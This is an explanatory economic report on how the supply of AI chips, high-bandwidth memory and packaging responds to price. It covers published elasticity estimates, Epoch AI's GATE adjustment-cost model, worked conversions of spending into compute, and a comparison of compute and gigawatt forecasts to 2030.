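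To measure supply elasticity, a researcher needs something that changes demand without affecting production costs, which economists call an instrument. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, uses the weather. During a heatwave, people turn on their air conditioning, which raises the price of power, and generators respond by producing more. If heatwaves raise the price by 10 percent and output by 2 percent, the supply elasticity is 0.2. The study's other instrument, industrial production, is riskier because an industrial boom can also raise generators' fuel costs.

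For AI chips, it is hard to find a demand shock like a heatwave. ChatGPT's release in 2022 took manufacturers by surprise, but it happened only once, and factories responded over several years in which their technology and costs also changed. US export controls reduced demand for HBM by shutting out most Chinese buyers, without changing what it cost SK Hynix to make a stack of memory. But other buyers needed much more HBM at about the same time, and a researcher would have little data because there are only three manufacturers and their contracts are mostly confidential.

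### Demand for wafers and memory

Measuring demand requires something that changes costs but not what buyers want. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) estimates the demand for foundry wafers made on the three newest processes, using the price of wafers made on very old processes (350 and 500 nanometres) as the instrument. Old and new wafers need similar silicon, chemicals and gases, so their costs tend to move together, but the old ones go into different products, such as cars and industrial equipment.

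An ordinary regression gives a demand elasticity of 0.78. With the instrument, it is 1.49 or 1.69, depending on which old process Miao uses. The identification problem would produce a gap like this, because a boom raises prices and sales together, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

If a boom reaches both markets at once, as the pandemic chip shortage did, the instrument fails and the estimate would be too low. But Miao also treats each process as a separate market, although a buyer put off by the price of one can sometimes use the previous one. Demand for a single process is therefore more elastic than demand for all advanced wafers, and the latter is what matters when AI companies are bidding for every process at once.

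The choice of demand elasticity can change a forecast considerably. At an AI share of 60 percent, using Miao's estimate would raise the residual supply elasticity from the earlier 0.5 to about 1.2.

Older studies of DRAM also found fairly elastic demand. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) cites estimates from 1.5 to 2.3 for memory and other chips. *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (Siebert, 2010) estimates an elasticity of about 1 for DRAM, using the costs of silicon, labour and energy among the instruments. These estimates describe computer and electronics makers choosing how much memory to buy, whereas an AI company buying a finished chip design has to take the amount of HBM that comes with it.

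### Learning by doing

Irwin and Klenow mainly studied how experience lowers costs. When a manufacturer starts making a new memory chip, up to 90 percent of its output can be faulty, and with practice that share can fall below 10 percent. In quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992, costs fell by an average of 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. Estimates for individual generations ranged from 10 to 27 percent. Manufacturers learned about three times as much from each chip they made as from each chip a competitor made.

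Learning makes the long-run supply of chips more elastic, because extra orders raise prices this year but also give manufacturers practice that lowers their costs later. It also makes the elasticity harder to measure, since past output keeps shifting the supply curve.

Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. Under their assumed demand elasticity of 1.8, a manufacturer with 20 percent of the market spends about 89 percent of the selling price to make one more chip, after subtracting the value of the experience it gains. This method works only if the manufacturer has spare capacity. That was a reasonable assumption for 1978 to 1992, when chip factories ran at between 43 and 78 percent of capacity, according to industry figures. In 2026, with memory makers sold out, the same method would overestimate production costs because the shortage has raised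 prices.

The results also depend on whether a study accounts for competition between generations of chips. Siebert estimates a learning rate of 20.9 percent for one DRAM generation, but only 11.7 percent if the model ignores the sales that each generation takes from the others. A study of AI chips would face the same problem, because Nvidia's Rubin chips compete with its Blackwell chips.

### Switching inputs

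*Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (Gosselin, 2026) estimates how easily 66 US industries replace one purchased input with another. It uses government tables of what each industry bought from the others from 1997 to 2024.

Suppose electronics become 10 percent more expensive relative to a carmaker's other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the carmaker cuts its purchases enough to keep electronics at the same share of its spending. If it is zero, the carmaker buys as much as before and the share rises by nearly 10 percent. Changes in spending shares therefore reveal the elasticity. Gosselin compares inputs within the same industry and year, so a good year for car sales, when carmakers buy more of everything, doesn't distort the result. But this doesn't correct for changes in the need for one input. If new safety features make carmakers want more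 chips and this pushes up chip prices, carmakers will look less able to substitute than they are.

The estimate of a single elasticity for all industries is 0.29, but most industries are more flexible than that. Oil producers and refiners lower the estimate because they can hardly substitute at all and their spending shares vary the most. The separate estimates are 0.53 for carmakers and 0.37 for makers of computers and electronics.

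Gosselin then simulates a 25 percent rise in the price of imported computers and electronics, including chips. Car prices rise by 2.43 percent if every industry has an elasticity of 0.29, but by only 1.69 percent, about 30 percent less, if each industry has its own estimated elasticity. The evidence that carmakers differ from the average is fairly weak, because the 90 percent confidence interval for their elasticity, about 0.31 to 0.75, only just excludes 0.29. Estimates for single industries also vary between studies. Gosselin finds an elasticity of zero for petroleum products, while Poirier and Vermandel, using a different method, find 1.08.

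None of these numbers measures substitution between logic and memory inside an AI chip. The figure for computers and electronics covers the whole industry's purchases, from metals to business services.

### Switching countries

Trade economists use the Armington elasticity to measure how readily buyers replace one country's goods with another's. *A Practical Approach to Estimating Sector-Level Substitution Elasticities with PPML* (Schreiber, 2022) estimates it from differences in freight costs and duties across countries and US customs districts. For computers and electronics, one statistical method gives 10.4 and another gives 44.8 from the same 2016 to 2020 import data, and Schreiber doesn't say which method is better. If trade costs for one country's goods rose by 1 percent relative to everyone else's, US spending on them would fall by about 9 percent under the first estimate and 35 percent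 under the second.

*Upstream, Downstream* (Phillips, 2024) looks separately at goods that manufacturers use to make other products. For such goods in computers and electronics, the elasticity is 8.45, the highest of any broad industry. Gosselin's Armington elasticity is only 1.45, but it measures a slightly different choice, between American goods and all imports, and is a single figure for all industries.

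High elasticities may make sense for laptops and cables, which many countries produce. But Taiwan makes 92 percent of the most advanced logic chips, so an AI company can't switch to another country's chips when a tariff makes Taiwanese ones more expensive.

| Elasticity | Product | Period | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Advanced foundry wafers (Miao) | 2000s to 2023 | Old wafers' prices as instrument | 1.49 to 1.69 |
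| Demand | DRAM (Siebert) | 1974 to 1996 | Input costs among the instruments | about 1 |
| Demand | Memory and other chips (cited by Irwin and Klenow) | 1970s and 1980s | Various | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Input substitution | Purchases by US electronics makers (Gosselin) | 1997 to 2024 | Changes in spending shares | 0.37 |
| Armington | US goods and imports, all industries (Gosselin) | 1997 to 2024 | Changes in spending shares | 1.45 |
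| Armington | Computers and electronics (Schreiber) | 2016 to 2020 | Differences in trade costs | 10.4 or 44.8 |
| Armington | Electronics used as inputs (Phillips) | Published 2024 | Differences in trade costs | 8.45 |
| Supply | AI chips, HBM or advanced packaging | | | None found |

### Prices that understate the shortage

Even with a good instrument, a researcher would need prices that reflect how scarce chips are, and TSMC's don't. *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* (Sims, July 2026) reported that memory makers had raised their prices fivefold since the previous year, while TSMC had kept its own fairly steady. *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10% in 2027* (CNA, citing Nikkei Asia) reported that TSMC plans to charge 5 to 10 percent more from the start of 2027. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, has said he would like to raise prices but will avoid abrupt increases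 like those of some memory companies.

TSMC can keep prices steady because it allocates wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder. Some customers have reportedly offered double the normal price, so the official price may be only half of what a wafer is worth to them. TSMC may charge an extra 10 to 15 percent for orders beyond what customers had forecast, and Tom's Hardware reports that some costs could rise by as much as 25 percent in total. The price with this surcharge is a better guide to the price of an additional wafer, but it is probably still too low.

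The 2027 increase is reportedly due to more expensive materials, equipment and overseas factories. If so, it mostly reflects a shift in the supply curve and provides little evidence of how many more wafers TSMC would make at a higher price.

Long contracts also hide scarcity. If memory makers sell half their output at last year's price and the price of the other half doubles, the average price rises by only 50 percent. But a buyer that needs more memory than its contract covers pays double for the extra.

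Chip designers' profits can also hide price changes. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is in a financial bubble, notes that chip companies earn high margins partly because supply can't keep up with demand. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and the components cost $10,000. If the components rise to $14,000 and Nvidia doesn't change its price, its gross margin falls from 75 to 65 percent and the buyer sees no increase. If Nvidia instead raises its price to $50,000 without paying suppliers more, component prices don't reflect the extra demand. A researcher could therefore get very different elasticities from chip prices and component prices. Shipments are a better measure of quantity than orders, which double ordering can inflate.

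Rental prices for GPUs, the processors used for most AI work, avoid some of these problems. Cloud companies can change their hourly rates quickly, so rates may rise in a shortage before TSMC's list prices do. But rental prices reflect the scarcity of installed chips and data-centre space, not just of new chips, and the rent for an older chip can fall simply because a better one has come out. Advertised rates also leave out private deals with large customers.

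To estimate the supply elasticity of new chips from rents, a researcher would first have to work out what a new chip is worth, which depends heavily on how long it stays useful. If a chip earns $1 after running costs for each hour customers use it, and they use it 80 percent of the time, it earns about $28,000 over four years but $21,000 over three, ignoring interest.

### A rough elasticity for packaging

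The published numbers for CoWoS allow only a rough estimate of elasticity. If TSMC raises the price by the full 20 percent reported and expands from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to its 2027 target of 227,000, capacity will grow by a factor of 2.14. Assuming a constant elasticity, its value is ln 2.14 ÷ ln 1.2, or about 4.2.

The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes at a time. The alternatives are illustrations.

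| Assumption | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Reported price increase and capacity target | 4.2 |
| Price rises by only 10 percent | 8.0 |
| Capacity grows by only 80 percent | 3.2 |
| Larger packages mean a quarter fewer chips per wafer | 2.6 |
| The price would have doubled if TSMC sold to the highest bidder | 1.1 |
| TSMC would have built three quarters of the extra capacity at the old price | 0.8 |

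The last assumption matters most. TSMC was expanding packaging rapidly long before anyone reported a 20 percent price increase, so it would probably have built much of the new capacity anyway. Tom's Hardware also reports that AI demand is straining CoWoS capacity, which suggests that the price is too low to balance supply and demand. Both effects make the estimate of 4.2 too high. But if half the price increase only covers more expensive equipment and testing, TSMC is responding to a smaller real increase, which makes the elasticity higher.

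The estimated supply elasticity of finished chips depends little on which of these numbers is right. In the earlier three-input calculation, replacing the assumed packaging elasticity of 0.5 with 4.2 raises the elasticity for the whole chip only from 0.27 to 0.30, because memory dominates the result. A reliable estimate for memory would improve forecasts much more, but it is especially hard to get because memory makers sign long contracts and change their products rapidly.

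## Converting a spending forecast into a compute forecast

Anyone who turns a spending forecast into a compute forecast has to assume a supply elasticity, since nobody has measured one. Even a forecaster who divides next year's budget by this year's chip price is assuming that supply is perfectly elastic.

### The basic formula

Suppose the number of chips supplied, *N*, responds to the price, *P*, with a constant elasticity *E*:

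*N* = *k* × *P*^*E*

Here *k* is the number of chips factories would make at a price of 1. Spending, *S*, is price times quantity, which equals *k* × *P*^(1 + *E*). Solving for the price and putting it back into the first equation shows how quantity depends on spending:

*N* is proportional to *S*^(*E*/(1 + *E*))

| Supply elasticity | Chips if spending doubles | Chips if spending rises eightfold |
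|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1.16 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.26 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 1.59 times | 4 times |
| Perfectly elastic | 2 times | 8 times |

The first row uses the earlier illustrative elasticity for a whole chip. The last column shows how errors build up over three doublings, after which using an elasticity of 0.5 rather than 2 changes the answer by a factor of two.

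If the three doublings take three years, though, new factories will open in the meantime. Those already planned increase *k*, the number of chips that chipmakers would make at the old price. Quantity is then proportional to *k*^(1/(1 + *E*)) × *S*^(*E*/(1 + *E*)). With an elasticity of 0.5, if spending doubles and planned factories raise *k* by 40 percent, buyers get 58 percent more chips and pay 27 percent more for each. The two exponents add up to 1, so the less supply responds to price, the more the forecast depends on factories already planned.

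Compute grows with chip performance as well as chip count. If each new chip does 30 percent more work than last year's, 58 percent more chips provide about 105 percent more compute. The forecaster should multiply by performance per chip rather than performance per dollar, because market figures for performance per dollar already include any price rise caused by a shortage and using them would count that rise twice.

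The formula also applies only to the spending of all AI buyers together. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Suppose they buy a quarter of new chips and double their spending while everyone else's budget stays the same. Total spending rises by 25 percent. With an elasticity of 0.27, the industry makes 5 percent more chips and the price rises by 19 percent. The three companies get 68 percent more chips, mostly because other buyers get 16 percent fewer.

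### GATE's adjustment costs

Epoch AI's GATE model doesn't use a constant elasticity. It simulates a planner who divides the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, research and other investment. Chips become more expensive when the planner tries to add them quickly:

*I* = *Q*/(*x* × *a* × *H*) × ((1 + *a* × *i* × *H*/*Q*)^*x* − 1)

- *Q* is the existing stock of compute, in operations per year.
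- *H* is hardware efficiency, the operations per year that one dollar of hardware provides.
- *i* is what a year's new hardware would cost if rapid expansion cost nothing extra.
- *I* is what it costs with the adjustment costs included.
- *a* is the adjustment timescale, 2 years by default. Its reciprocal is roughly the growth rate at which the extra costs become significant, so 50 percent a year.
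- *x* is the exponent, 4 by default. A higher exponent makes costs rise more steeply.

The ratio of compute added in a year to the existing stock is *g* = *i* × *H*/*Q*. If *g* is 1, the year's new chips have as much computing power as all the chips already installed.

Differentiating *I* with respect to *i* gives the cost of one more dollar's worth of hardware:

marginal cost multiple = (1 + *a* × *g*)^(*x* − 1)

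When *g* rises by 1 percent, this multiple rises by (*x* − 1) × *a* × *g*/(1 + *a* × *g*) percent. If chips sell for what the last one costs to make, the supply elasticity is the inverse:

implied elasticity = (1 + *a* × *g*)/((*x* − 1) × *a* × *g*)

The table applies both formulas with GATE's default values. Its last column allows for the elasticity falling as buyers add more chips.

| Yearly additions relative to stock (*g*) | Marginal cost multiple | Average cost multiple | Implied elasticity | Extra chips if spending doubles |
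|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.89 | 36% |
| 1 | 27 | 10 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 64 | 21 | 0.44 | 23% |
| Very large | No limit | No limit | 0.33 | 19% |

The second row describes an industry that isn't growing. GATE assumes that 30 percent of the compute stock wears out each year, so *g* has to be 0.3 just to replace what wears out. Even then, the last chip costs four times as much as it would without adjustment costs.

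### Where the exponent and timescale come from

Both parameters are judgements. *GATE* uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. It chooses 4 for chips, with a range of 3 to 5, arguing that chip production must be harder to expand because its supply chain is so specialised. The timescale comes from VerWey's construction times of about two years. These exclude the ramp to full output, so the 4-year upper end of *GATE*'s range may be more realistic for a new factory.

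GATE reports no test of how its results change with these two parameters, although users can vary them in the online version. When *g* is 1, the ends of both ranges give the following results:

| Exponent | Timescale | Marginal cost multiple | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 years | 27 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 years | 625 | 0.31 |

The cost multiple varies by a factor of more than 150, but the elasticity varies by a factor of only about three. At these elasticities, doubling the budget would buy 18 to 41 percent more chips. GATE is therefore more useful for estimating how supply responds to extra money than for estimating what a chip costs.

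### Checking the starting costs

GATE takes its starting value of *H* from the price of Nvidia's H100, which it puts at about $30,000 in one place and $40,000 in another. At either price, a dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations per year. This is a market price, so it includes Nvidia's profit margin. Buyers were paying it when the supply of AI chips was already growing fast, so it also includes whatever the rush to expand had added to costs, and the equation then multiplies it again.

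Epoch AI's estimate that quarterly additions double every nine months implies that the installed stock grows about 2.5-fold a year, so *g* is about 1.5. With the default parameters, one more H100 would then cost 64 times $30,000, or $1.9 million. Comparing additions with the stock as it grows during the year, instead of with the stock in January, lowers *g* to 0.92 and the multiple to 23. The chip would still cost about $700,000. (The record for computing capacity at a single data centre is no substitute for this growth rate. It has doubled every seven months, faster than the total.)

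The starting investment of $200 billion a year has a similar problem. It is based on major AI firms' spending in 2024, which presumably included buildings and power, while the price per operation covers only the chip.

How much compute the $200 billion buys depends on the starting stock, which GATE does not state explicitly. It cites estimates of around 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 operations per year for the world's AI hardware, but assumes that only about 10^28 is available for running AI. If the stock is 3 × 10^29, the money adds 29 percent to it, at an average of 2.3 times the H100 price. If the stock is 10^28, the money adds 128 percent, at an average of 16 times the H100 price, and adjustment costs account for $187 billion of the $200 billion.

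A forecaster can avoid these problems by treating today's price as the price at today's growth rate and using the equation only to calculate changes from it. For example, if yearly additions rose by a third, from 1.5 to 2 times the stock, the price per chip would rise by a factor of (5/4)^3, or 1.95.

### Supply that grows with the stock

In GATE, the extra cost depends on how fast the stock grows, not on its size. If spending doubles permanently in an industry that was only replacing worn-out chips, buyers get about 36 percent more chips in the first year. The larger stock then makes it easier to add chips, so the price falls. Eventually the stock doubles and the price returns to its original level. GATE's supply is thus inelastic over one year but perfectly elastic in the very long run.

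This is hard to reconcile with recent memory prices. AI compute has grown at a roughly steady rate since 2024, so GATE's cost multiple should have barely changed, yet memory makers raised their prices fivefold in about a year. GATE's equation doesn't account for the shrinking amount of DRAM capacity that memory makers can still divert from phones and PCs. The stock of AI chips is also a poor measure of manufacturing capacity, because having more chips installed doesn't help SK Hynix make more memory. *GATE* acknowledges that its rising costs may not fully capture the constraint of advanced chip manufacturing.

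Despite adjustment costs, the planner in *GATE* immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI under the default settings. Epoch AI later gave the model's optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion. The planner accepts the adjustment costs because it expects AI to automate most work eventually, and reaching that point sooner is extremely valuable.

GATE also predicts that investment in compute alone could rise about 50-fold. If that happened in one year, the adjustment-cost equation would give only three to five times as many chips, depending on the starting stock. Epoch AI calls the model's quantitative predictions uncertain and unreliable and says they are not its own forecasts.

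### An earlier model and a later one

Several of GATE's ideas come from Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could automate work. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's approach, describes two feedback loops that involve hardware. As AI automates more tasks, it attracts more investment. It also speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper.

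Davidson estimated the effect of hardware research from data on graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2022. GATE presents the result as follows: each doubling of research effort eventually yields about 5.2 doublings of hardware efficiency. In a model with only this effect, doubling the chip budget would buy twice as many chips right away and even more later.

GATE keeps the research effect but makes rapid expansion expensive, and research can't offset that expense within a year. At the start of a simulation, hardware efficiency improves by 27.5 percent a year, and doubling research spending raises this only to about 30 percent.

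Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, include an explicit supply elasticity for compute in their model of why AI might eliminate jobs in existing businesses before new businesses create others. Compute supply in the model has the same form as the basic formula above. The elasticity is 1 in the main case and 0.25 and 4 in the alternatives, all of which are scenarios rather than estimates.

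Esposito and Zhang simulate an AI improvement that makes compute 50 percent more efficient and new projects easier to start. The table shows the results after 15 years. The last column comes from the basic formula.

| Elasticity of compute supply | Rise in consumption | Rise in real wages | Extra compute if spending doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.7% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 4.4% | 41% |
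| 4 | 8.0% | 5.8% | 74% |

The elasticity makes much less difference to consumption than to the amount of compute a given budget buys. One reason may be that households in the model own the compute suppliers, so they get back some of what high prices cost them. If the elasticity is *E*, the share of compute spending that covers the real cost of supply is *E*/(1 + *E*), and the rest is profit. That share is half when the elasticity is 1 and a fifth when it is 0.25.

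This supply curve, unlike GATE's, does not shift over the 15 years. A fixed curve works for comparing scenarios, but a 15-year compute forecast would have to include new factories.

### Cloud companies' capital spending in 2026

TrendForce expects the capital spending of the big cloud companies to rise 98 percent in 2026. Converting this into compute requires separating spending on chips from spending on buildings and power, which have their own supply limits. TrendForce separates only memory from everything else, so its breakdown doesn't help.

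The following illustration assumes that chips and servers made up 60 percent of capital spending in 2025, that buildings and power cost the same per chip in 2025 and 2026, and that chipmakers had already planned to make 40 percent more chips in 2026 at 2025 prices.

Since every chip needs a place in a data centre, total spending is the number of chips times the full cost of installing one. With 2025 values set to 1, this gives two equations:

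1.98 = *N* × (0.6 × *P* + 0.4)

*N* = 1.4 × *P*^*E*

The table shows the solutions. For new compute, it uses GATE's 27.5 percent as the improvement in each chip.

| Supply elasticity | More chips | Rise in chip price | Chips' share of spending | New compute compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 55% | 46% | 69% | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 63% | 36% | 67% | 2.1 times |
| 1.1 | 75% | 22% | 65% | 2.2 times |
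| 2 | 82% | 14% | 63% | 2.3 times |
| Perfectly elastic | 98% | 0% | 60% | 2.5 times |

The first and third rows use the elasticities from the earlier three-input example, which are 0.27 if Nvidia keeps its percentage margin and 1.1 if it keeps its dollar margin. Nvidia's pricing therefore makes a difference of 20 percentage points to the number of chips the cloud companies get.

For the compute available at the end of the year, the elasticity matters less. If the additions of 2025 made up 60 percent of the stock at the end of that year, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a stock 2.2 times as large by the end of 2026, compared with 2.5 times if supply is perfectly elastic. (Both figures ignore retirements and assume that all AI buyers increase their spending as the cloud companies do.)

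The assumed 60 percent share for chips hardly affects the result. With an elasticity of 0.5, the companies get 68 percent more chips if the share was 40 percent in 2025, and 60 percent more if it was 80 percent. The cost of buildings and power per chip matters more. If it rises by half, perhaps because new chips use more electricity or grid connections are scarce, the number of chips grows by 52 percent instead of 63. Some of the buildings that companies pay for in 2026 will also hold chips delivered in 2027, which leaves less money for chips in 2026.

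Planned factory output matters most to the compute forecast, more than the budget does. With an elasticity of 0.5, the companies get 34 percent more chips if chipmakers had planned no expansion, and 88 percent more if chipmakers had planned to expand output by 80 percent. That gap is twice as wide as the gap between the results for elasticities of 0.27 and 2.

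## Forecasting compute from factory capacity

Since planned factory output affects a compute forecast more than the budget does, many forecasters start from the factories. They add up the wafers, memory and packaging that AI companies can get, work out how many chips these allow, and convert them into computing power. This bottom-up method assumes that AI companies will buy everything the factories make, which has been a safe assumption so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

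The method still requires an assumption about elasticity. A forecaster who assumes AI companies will get 18 percent of the world's advanced wafers is also predicting how far they can outbid phone makers.

### Working out one year

The following illustration estimates the compute shipped in 2026. It treats every AI chip as an Nvidia B300, which has two logic dies and 288 gigabytes of memory.

For logic, Epoch AI estimates that foundries made nearly 1.1 million 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.34 million a year. Suppose AI processors get 18 percent of these wafers, up from about 12 percent in 2025. If 62 large dies fit on a wafer and 65 percent of them work, each wafer provides about 40 good dies, enough for 20 two-die chips.

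Chips shipped in 2026 used packaging capacity from roughly November 2025 to October 2026. Epoch AI's year-end figures imply about 960,000 wafers over those months. Epoch AI finds the number of packages per wafer by arranging each package's dies and memory stacks, which are 11 millimetres square, into a rectangle and counting how many of these rectangles fit on the circular wafer. The illustration uses 16 packages per wafer.

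Chiam and colleagues' figures imply demand for about 4.3 billion gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. Suppose memory makers can supply 4 billion.

| | Logic | Memory | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| World supply | 4.34 million wafers | 4 billion GB | 960,000 wafers |
| AI's share | 18% | 90% | 87% |
| Needed per chip | 1/20 wafer | 288 GB | 1/16 wafer |
| Packages that work | 93% | 93% | 93% |
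| Possible chips | 14.5 million | 11.6 million | 12.4 million |

Memory is the tightest limit, so the industry ships 11.6 million chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 total about 800,000 chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. At that ratio, the year's 11.6 million chips add 29 million H100 equivalents.

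These add to the chips already installed, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at 17.1 million H100 equivalents worldwide. If owners retire 5 percent of those during the year, the total stock at the end of 2026 is about 45 million H100 equivalents. If chips take two months to install after delivery, about 38 million of that total is in use on 31 December.

Extrapolating from recent growth gives a similar estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 11.4 million of Stanford's 17.1 million must have been added that year. Multiplying that by 2.5, the yearly growth rate since 2024, gives 28.5 million for 2026. The close match is partly luck, since several of the inputs are guesses.

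The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low and high values | New compute (million H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 2.0 and 3.4 H100s | 23 to 40 |
| Memory supply | 3.2 and 4.8 billion GB | 23 to 31 |
| AI's share of logic | 12% and 25% | 24 to 29 |
| Packaging supply | 20% less and 20% more | 25 to 29 |
| Logic dies that work | 50% and 85% | 28 to 29 |

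Performance per chip matters most because total compute is the number of chips the factories make multiplied by the performance of each. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that a Rubin would have the performance of six H100s. The high value uses that figure and assumes that a quarter of the chips are Rubins.

The other ranges are lopsided because only the scarcest input limits output. For example, 20 percent more memory raises output by only 7 percent before packaging runs out. A forecaster who uses the most likely value for every input will therefore tend to overestimate the number of chips.

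H100 equivalents are also an imperfect measure of useful work, because they are calculated from chip specifications. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity based on specifications grew 2.6-fold.

### The main projections

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* assumed that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. It concluded that by 2030 one developer could probably devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to a single training run. Its estimates ranged from 20 million to 400 million, mainly because of uncertainty about packaging and memory.

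Dean's forecast appeared in April 2025 as part of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Dean expected raw packaging and memory capacity to double each year, but chip output to grow only 1.65 times a year because manufacturing would become harder. Chip performance for a given size would also grow 1.35 times a year. Together, these rates would increase compute about 2.2 times a year, bringing the world stock to 100 million H100 equivalents by December 2027.

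The AI Futures Project also estimated in 2025 that AI data centres would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 projection written for a scenario about Europe, draws on that work but assumes that EUV lithography will limit growth. In its forecast, growth slows from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times, and capacity reaches 373 gigawatts by 2031.

In March 2026, Patel estimated an upper limit on AI chip production from the number of EUV machines. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Together these take around 2 million passes through an EUV machine. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year takes roughly three and a half machines. Patel expects about 700 machines by 2030, enough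 for 200 gigawatts of chips a year if AI used all of them.

Other projections are much lower. The energy research firm Enverus expects factories to produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) starts from 2.3 gigawatts today, while Epoch AI put the total at tens of gigawatts in late 2025. Structure Research presumably uses a narrower definition.

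The table converts these projections to the power of whole data centres, including cooling and other overheads. This adds 20 to 30 percent to Patel's figure. The Enverus figure seems to cover only the chips, so the table doubles it, using the ratio from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The conversion for Epoch AI's 2024 study is based on an assumed 425 watts per H100 equivalent in 2030, a quarter of the 2024 level, in line with the efficiency gains projected in the study.

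| Projection | Published | What it covers | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | One developer's training run, 2030 | 43 (9 to 170) |
| Dean | April 2025 | World stock, end of 2027 | 62 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | World stock, 2030 | 435 |
| Structure Research | July 2026 | World stock, 2030 | 150 |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | World stock, 2031 | 373 |
| Recent trend continued | Illustration | World stock, end of 2030 | about 810 |
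| Enverus | June 2026 | Chips made in 2030 | 50 (36 to 70) |
| Patel | March 2026 | Upper limit on chips made in 2030 | 240 to 260 |

The trend row starts from Europe 2031's estimate of 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, about 20 of which would have arrived in 2025. New compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, so the power needed for each year's new chips grows by a factor of 1.8. The chips added in 2030 alone would need about 360 gigawatts, well above Patel's limit. If AI got half the EUV machines, it would reach the limit in 2029.

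That limit may be too low. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the 230 that ASML quotes for its current model. If factories achieved half of ASML's figure, the same 700 machines could make about 300 gigawatts of chips a year, before overheads.

Most of the gap between Patel's and Enverus's figures comes from how much EUV capacity they think AI companies can bid away from other buyers, rather than from how many machines they think there will be. Enverus expects AI to use around 30 percent of EUV capacity in 2030, up from 20 to 25 percent in 2025. Thirty percent of Patel's limit is 72 to 78 gigawatts, not far above Enverus's range.

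### How earlier forecasts turned out

Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, thought the world's data-centre capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40 percent a year, even with explosive demand for AI, because of shortages of specialised equipment, grid connections and sites. AI compute has grown much faster than that, but their claim covered all data centres and may well have held. SemiAnalysis data in Epoch AI's 2024 study put North American capacity at about 36 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 48 a year later, an increase of 33 percent.

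If total data-centre capacity can grow by at most 40 percent a year, AI's share of it can still grow much faster. At the end of 2023, AI used about 3 of North America's 36 gigawatts. Suppose the total grew by 40 percent a year for two years and AI took 60 percent of the new capacity. AI's capacity would then grow from 3 to about 24 gigawatts, multiplying by 2.8 each year. With chips becoming 40 percent more efficient each year, AI compute would grow almost fourfold a year.

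The real mistake in Pilz and Heim's 2023 study was about demand. The study reported expected market growth of only about 10 percent a year. The International Energy Agency has since used satellite images to track purpose-built AI data centres, and reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months.

Epoch AI's 2024 study underestimated packaging capacity. It cited TSMC's plan to expand by 60 percent a year, which would have brought capacity to about 54,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, while later estimates put it at 65,000 to 75,000. Epoch AI also thought Nvidia might outbid Apple and Qualcomm for wafers, but left this out of its main forecast. By 2026, AI chips accounted for most of TSMC's 3-nanometre output. It is too early to judge the study's forecast for 2030, though its range for growth in chip production looks reasonable.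 If new compute grew 2.7 times in 2025 and each chip was about 1.6 times as powerful, the number of chips grew by roughly 70 percent.

Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, close to Stanford's 17.1 million, but two errors partly cancelled out. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while a tripling to 17.1 million implies a starting stock of 5.7 million, and the stock grew faster in 2025 than Dean forecast. Some of the difference between the starting figures may come from different definitions, since Epoch AI's sales data leave out many chips from before 2024.

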